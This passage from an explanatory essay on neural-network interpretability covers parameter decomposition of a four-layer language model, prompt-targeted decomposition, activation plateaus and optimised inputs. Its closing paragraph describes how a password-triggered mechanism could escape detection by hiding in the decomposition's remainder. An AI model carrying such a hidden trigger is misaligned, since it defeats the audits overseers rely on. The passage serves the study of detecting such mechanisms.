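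Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the exponent α. Doubling every weight, for example, multiplies all the eigenvalues by 4, which preserves the shape of the spectrum. Rescaling single units does change the shape. Suppose two hidden ReLU units each read a different input with a weight of 1, so that both eigenvalues are 1. Multiplying the first unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 changes the eigenvalues to 100 and 1 but leaves the network's outputs the same. Attention heads allow similar changes, since a head's output depends on two of its matrices only through their product. Ordinary training may rarely produce such lopsided weights, which would explain why α is useful in practice. If so, its usefulness depends on how people train networks as well as on what the networks compute.

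### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts instead of computing a single number. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements: the parts must add up to the original weights, the network should use as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be simple. In the earliest version of the method, each part was as large as the whole network, which took too much memory for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* uses much smaller parts and tests them by removing random combinations, but its experiments were mostly on toy models.

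In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile. They express each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder, Δ. Each subcomponent is a matrix UVᵀ that reads activations along one direction, V, and writes along another, U.

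A second network then takes the model's activations on a passage and gives every subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. If the importance is 0, removing the subcomponent, fully or partly, should not change the model's output. The same should hold for any combination of unimportant subcomponents. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimiser has chosen to change the output as much as possible.

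The training objective has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-L2 | A gap between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | Weights only |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in output after random removals | Weights and text |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in output after the most damaging removals | Weights and text |
| Importance minimality | Many important subcomponents at one token | Weights and text |
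| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many tokens | Weights and text |

The first term can't identify the parts by itself, because there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum. In the |x| network, the first layer's weights form the column (1, −1). One way to split it is (1, 0) + (0, −1), with one part per hidden unit. Another is (1, −0.5) + (0, −0.5). On positive inputs, the first part alone gives the right output in both cases, and adding any amount of the second part doesn't change that output, so all five terms are equal for the two splits. On negative inputs, the first split needs only its second part, while the other split needs both parts. Importance minimality therefore favours the first split only if the data include negative inputs.

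The proportions matter too. If a subcomponent is important on m of N inputs, the frequency term charges it (m/N) × log₂(1 + m). Compare leaving the column (1, −1) whole with splitting it into one part per unit, on 100 inputs:

| Negative inputs | Penalty if whole | Penalty if split |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.66 | 5.67 |
| 1 | 6.66 | 6.59 |
| 0 | 6.66 | 6.66 |

Each input needs exactly one part with or without the split, so importance minimality doesn't favour either option. The frequency term clearly favours the split when positive and negative numbers are balanced, but only barely when negative numbers are rare. A mechanism that the network rarely uses on the text may therefore stay fused with a common one.

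Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of the language model had room for 38,912 subcomponents and used 9,972. About 205 were important at a typical token. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions like "and" and "but". When the researchers kept only the important subcomponents at each token, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

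Removing some combinations of the unimportant subcomponents damages the model. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues think their decomposition should be more robust, but they don't consider complete robustness desirable, because an unrestricted search can add up many tiny, irrelevant effects until they matter.

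Once a network has been split into subcomponents, some questions about it can be answered with almost no text. An attention layer uses queries and keys to decide which earlier tokens to read from. Bushnaq and colleagues used the weights to calculate how strongly each query subcomponent interacts with each key subcomponent at every distance between tokens. They needed text only to find the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation, because flipping the signs of both U and V leaves the subcomponent unchanged. One pair interacted strongly at short distances in several heads, which suggested that the pair directs attention to recent tokens. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to those tokens.

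### Do the parts change with the data?

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed the same four-layer model for just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and found 77 subcomponents. The same two prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the decomposition based on the whole Pile.

Part of the difference arises because two subcomponents in the same matrix can merge into one if they are always active together, and in a constant ratio, on the chosen prompts. The prompts may also use only part of a mechanism. In a toy model, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a step that copies two numbers unchanged. With a single input feature as the target, they recovered only the one-dimensional slice of the step that this feature used, but with three features they recovered the whole step.

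The 77 subcomponents aren't arbitrary, however. Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated the decomposition on each prompt separately, and 69 of the 77 closely matched a subcomponent from at least one of those runs. A second random seed also gave similar subcomponents, especially in the directions they read from.

The method still needed ordinary text. A decomposition fitted to the two prompts alone reproduced the model's answers to them, but the subcomponents were unconstrained in directions that the prompts never used, and removing one of them made predictions on other text much worse. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore added a second stream of text from the Pile, where the remainder Δ handles everything the prompts don't involve. They applied this version to a 12-layer model and swapped the output directions of subcomponents specific to each prompt. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with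 "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

This is good evidence that the subcomponents correspond to something in the weights, because the training objective did not include the exchange. That evidence is compatible with the change from 1,708 to 77, since two decompositions can both be accurate when different data require them to draw different distinctions.

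The same two researchers targeted CSS, a language for styling web pages, and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model built from these alone predicted CSS much as the original did but failed on every other language they tried. They also found preliminary signs that the decomposition had missed some redundant mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the output, the penalties favor keeping one and leaving the other in Δ.

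With the full Pile, the number of subcomponents seems more definite than which subcomponents they are. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the available capacity from half to four times the original amount, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count, while transcoders used nearly all their capacity. But when the researchers changed only the random seed, the closest matches between two decompositions had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for U and 0.52 for V, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents and 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of a single correct one.

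None of these experiments compared two broad collections of text on one model, as the experiment with 73 SAEs trained on GPT-2 did. The newest version of the method also relies more explicitly on activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) learns features of the activations and parts of the weights together, so that each part reads and writes recognisable features. This version has been used on Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times the size of the one that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

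### Pushing activations off course

Another approach is to take the activations for a few short passages, change them slightly, and measure the effect on later layers. In an early experiment described in his interim report on activation plateaus, Heimersheim ran GPT-2 small on ten-token passages of web text, rotated the activations at an early layer towards random directions, and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. They barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When he started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change at once. Real activations therefore sit on plateaus, where random changes affect predictions less than expected.

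If the network is suppressing noise while letting its own features through, a push along a single feature should leave the plateau sooner than an equal push spread over two features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this with pairs of directions. For each pair, they measured how far they had to rotate the activations to leave the plateau along either direction and along mixtures of the two. They then divided each mixture's two components by the distances needed along the pure directions and fitted the curve

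x^p + y^p = 1.

If p is 2, a mixture works as well as either pure direction, so the pair has no special status in the network. If p is larger, you have to move further along a mixture to get the same effect. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the distance grows by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1 when p is 2, 1.05 when p is 2.3, and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
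|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Active SAE features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Directions found by searching for large effects on later layers | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Differences between unrelated passages | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| PCA directions | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
| Random directions | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |

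An exponent of 2.3 means an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction, so the effect is small but consistent. The directions from matched prompts had exponents above 2 on average in all six models, and the exponent fell steadily to 2 as the researchers rotated these directions towards random ones. The comparison with directions from unrelated passages is especially useful, because these also come from real activations and differ mainly in having no shared concept.

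The true exponent for features may be higher. In a toy network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 along the features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

This method needs far less data than training an SAE. The starting activations came from 30 five-token passages of web text, and the exponent for matched prompts stayed above 2 when the passages came from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia or program code instead. But random vectors can't easily replace real text, because the GPT-2 experiment found no plateau around them. The candidate directions also depend on data, since someone has to write the matched prompts or train the SAE that produces them.

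The plateaus may also have a different cause. Text might produce activations only on a thin surface within the much larger activation space, and later layers might push stray activations back towards that surface. The plateaus would then partly reflect where ordinary text puts the activations.

### Inputs made by optimisation

Researchers can also create inputs instead of collecting them. *DORA* (data-agnostic representation analysis; Bykov et al., 2023) does this for image networks. For each unit in a layer, it starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit more active, then records how strongly the layer's other units respond to the finished image. Two units count as similar if the images made for one also activate the other. Units unlike all the rest are worth inspecting. In popular image networks, some of these outliers detected watermarks, which are unrelated to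 the objects the networks were supposed to recognise.

The |x| network shows why this can help. If the search for an input that activates the second unit starts at −0.1, it moves to larger and larger negative numbers, so it finds what the unit responds to without a dataset that contains them. If the search starts at 1, the unit's activation is zero and small changes to the input don't affect it, so the search stays where it is. The researcher has to choose where the search starts and, because the unit's activation has no maximum, how far it may go. These choices take over some of the role of a probe dataset.

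Optimised inputs can mislead, because an input that strongly activates a unit may look nothing like the inputs that activate it in ordinary use.

### The cost of covering every input

In principle, we can derive statements about all inputs at once from the weights, but in practice this either takes a lot of computation or gives loose results. Suppose we want the largest output of the |x| network when x is between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit can reach 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper bound of 2. This bound is valid but twice the true maximum, because the units never reach 1 on the same input.

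Treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases gives the right answer, 1. But every additional ReLU unit can double the number of cases. With 20 units there may be about a million, and with 3,072 units about 10⁹²⁵. Many of these cases can't occur, and good algorithms skip large groups of them, but no known method is fast on every large network.

Loose bounds also get looser with depth. A network's steepest slope can't exceed the product of its layers' largest stretching factors. In the |x| network both factors are √2, so the bound is 2, although the steepest slope is actually 1. Ten copies chained together still compute |x|, but the bound rises to 1,024.

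Listing all possible inputs is no more feasible for a language model. The four-layer transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and reads up to 512 at a time, so it has about 10²⁴⁰⁷ possible full-length inputs. Researchers who verify image networks often settle for a narrower claim, such as that no tiny change to a particular photograph will alter its label. That claim covers infinitely many images, but someone has to choose the photographs, so this method also needs a probe dataset.

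Sampling takes much less compute, but it can miss behaviour that only a rare input, such as a password, sets off. The decomposition of the four-layer transformer processed about 13 billion tokens, which probably did not include a phrase that occurs once in a trillion tokens. If the model had a mechanism that responded only to this phrase, the mechanism's weights would still be included in the sum of the parts, but the other four terms of the objective would not reward separating them from the rest. The mechanism could be in the remainder, or inside a subcomponent that seemed to do something else.
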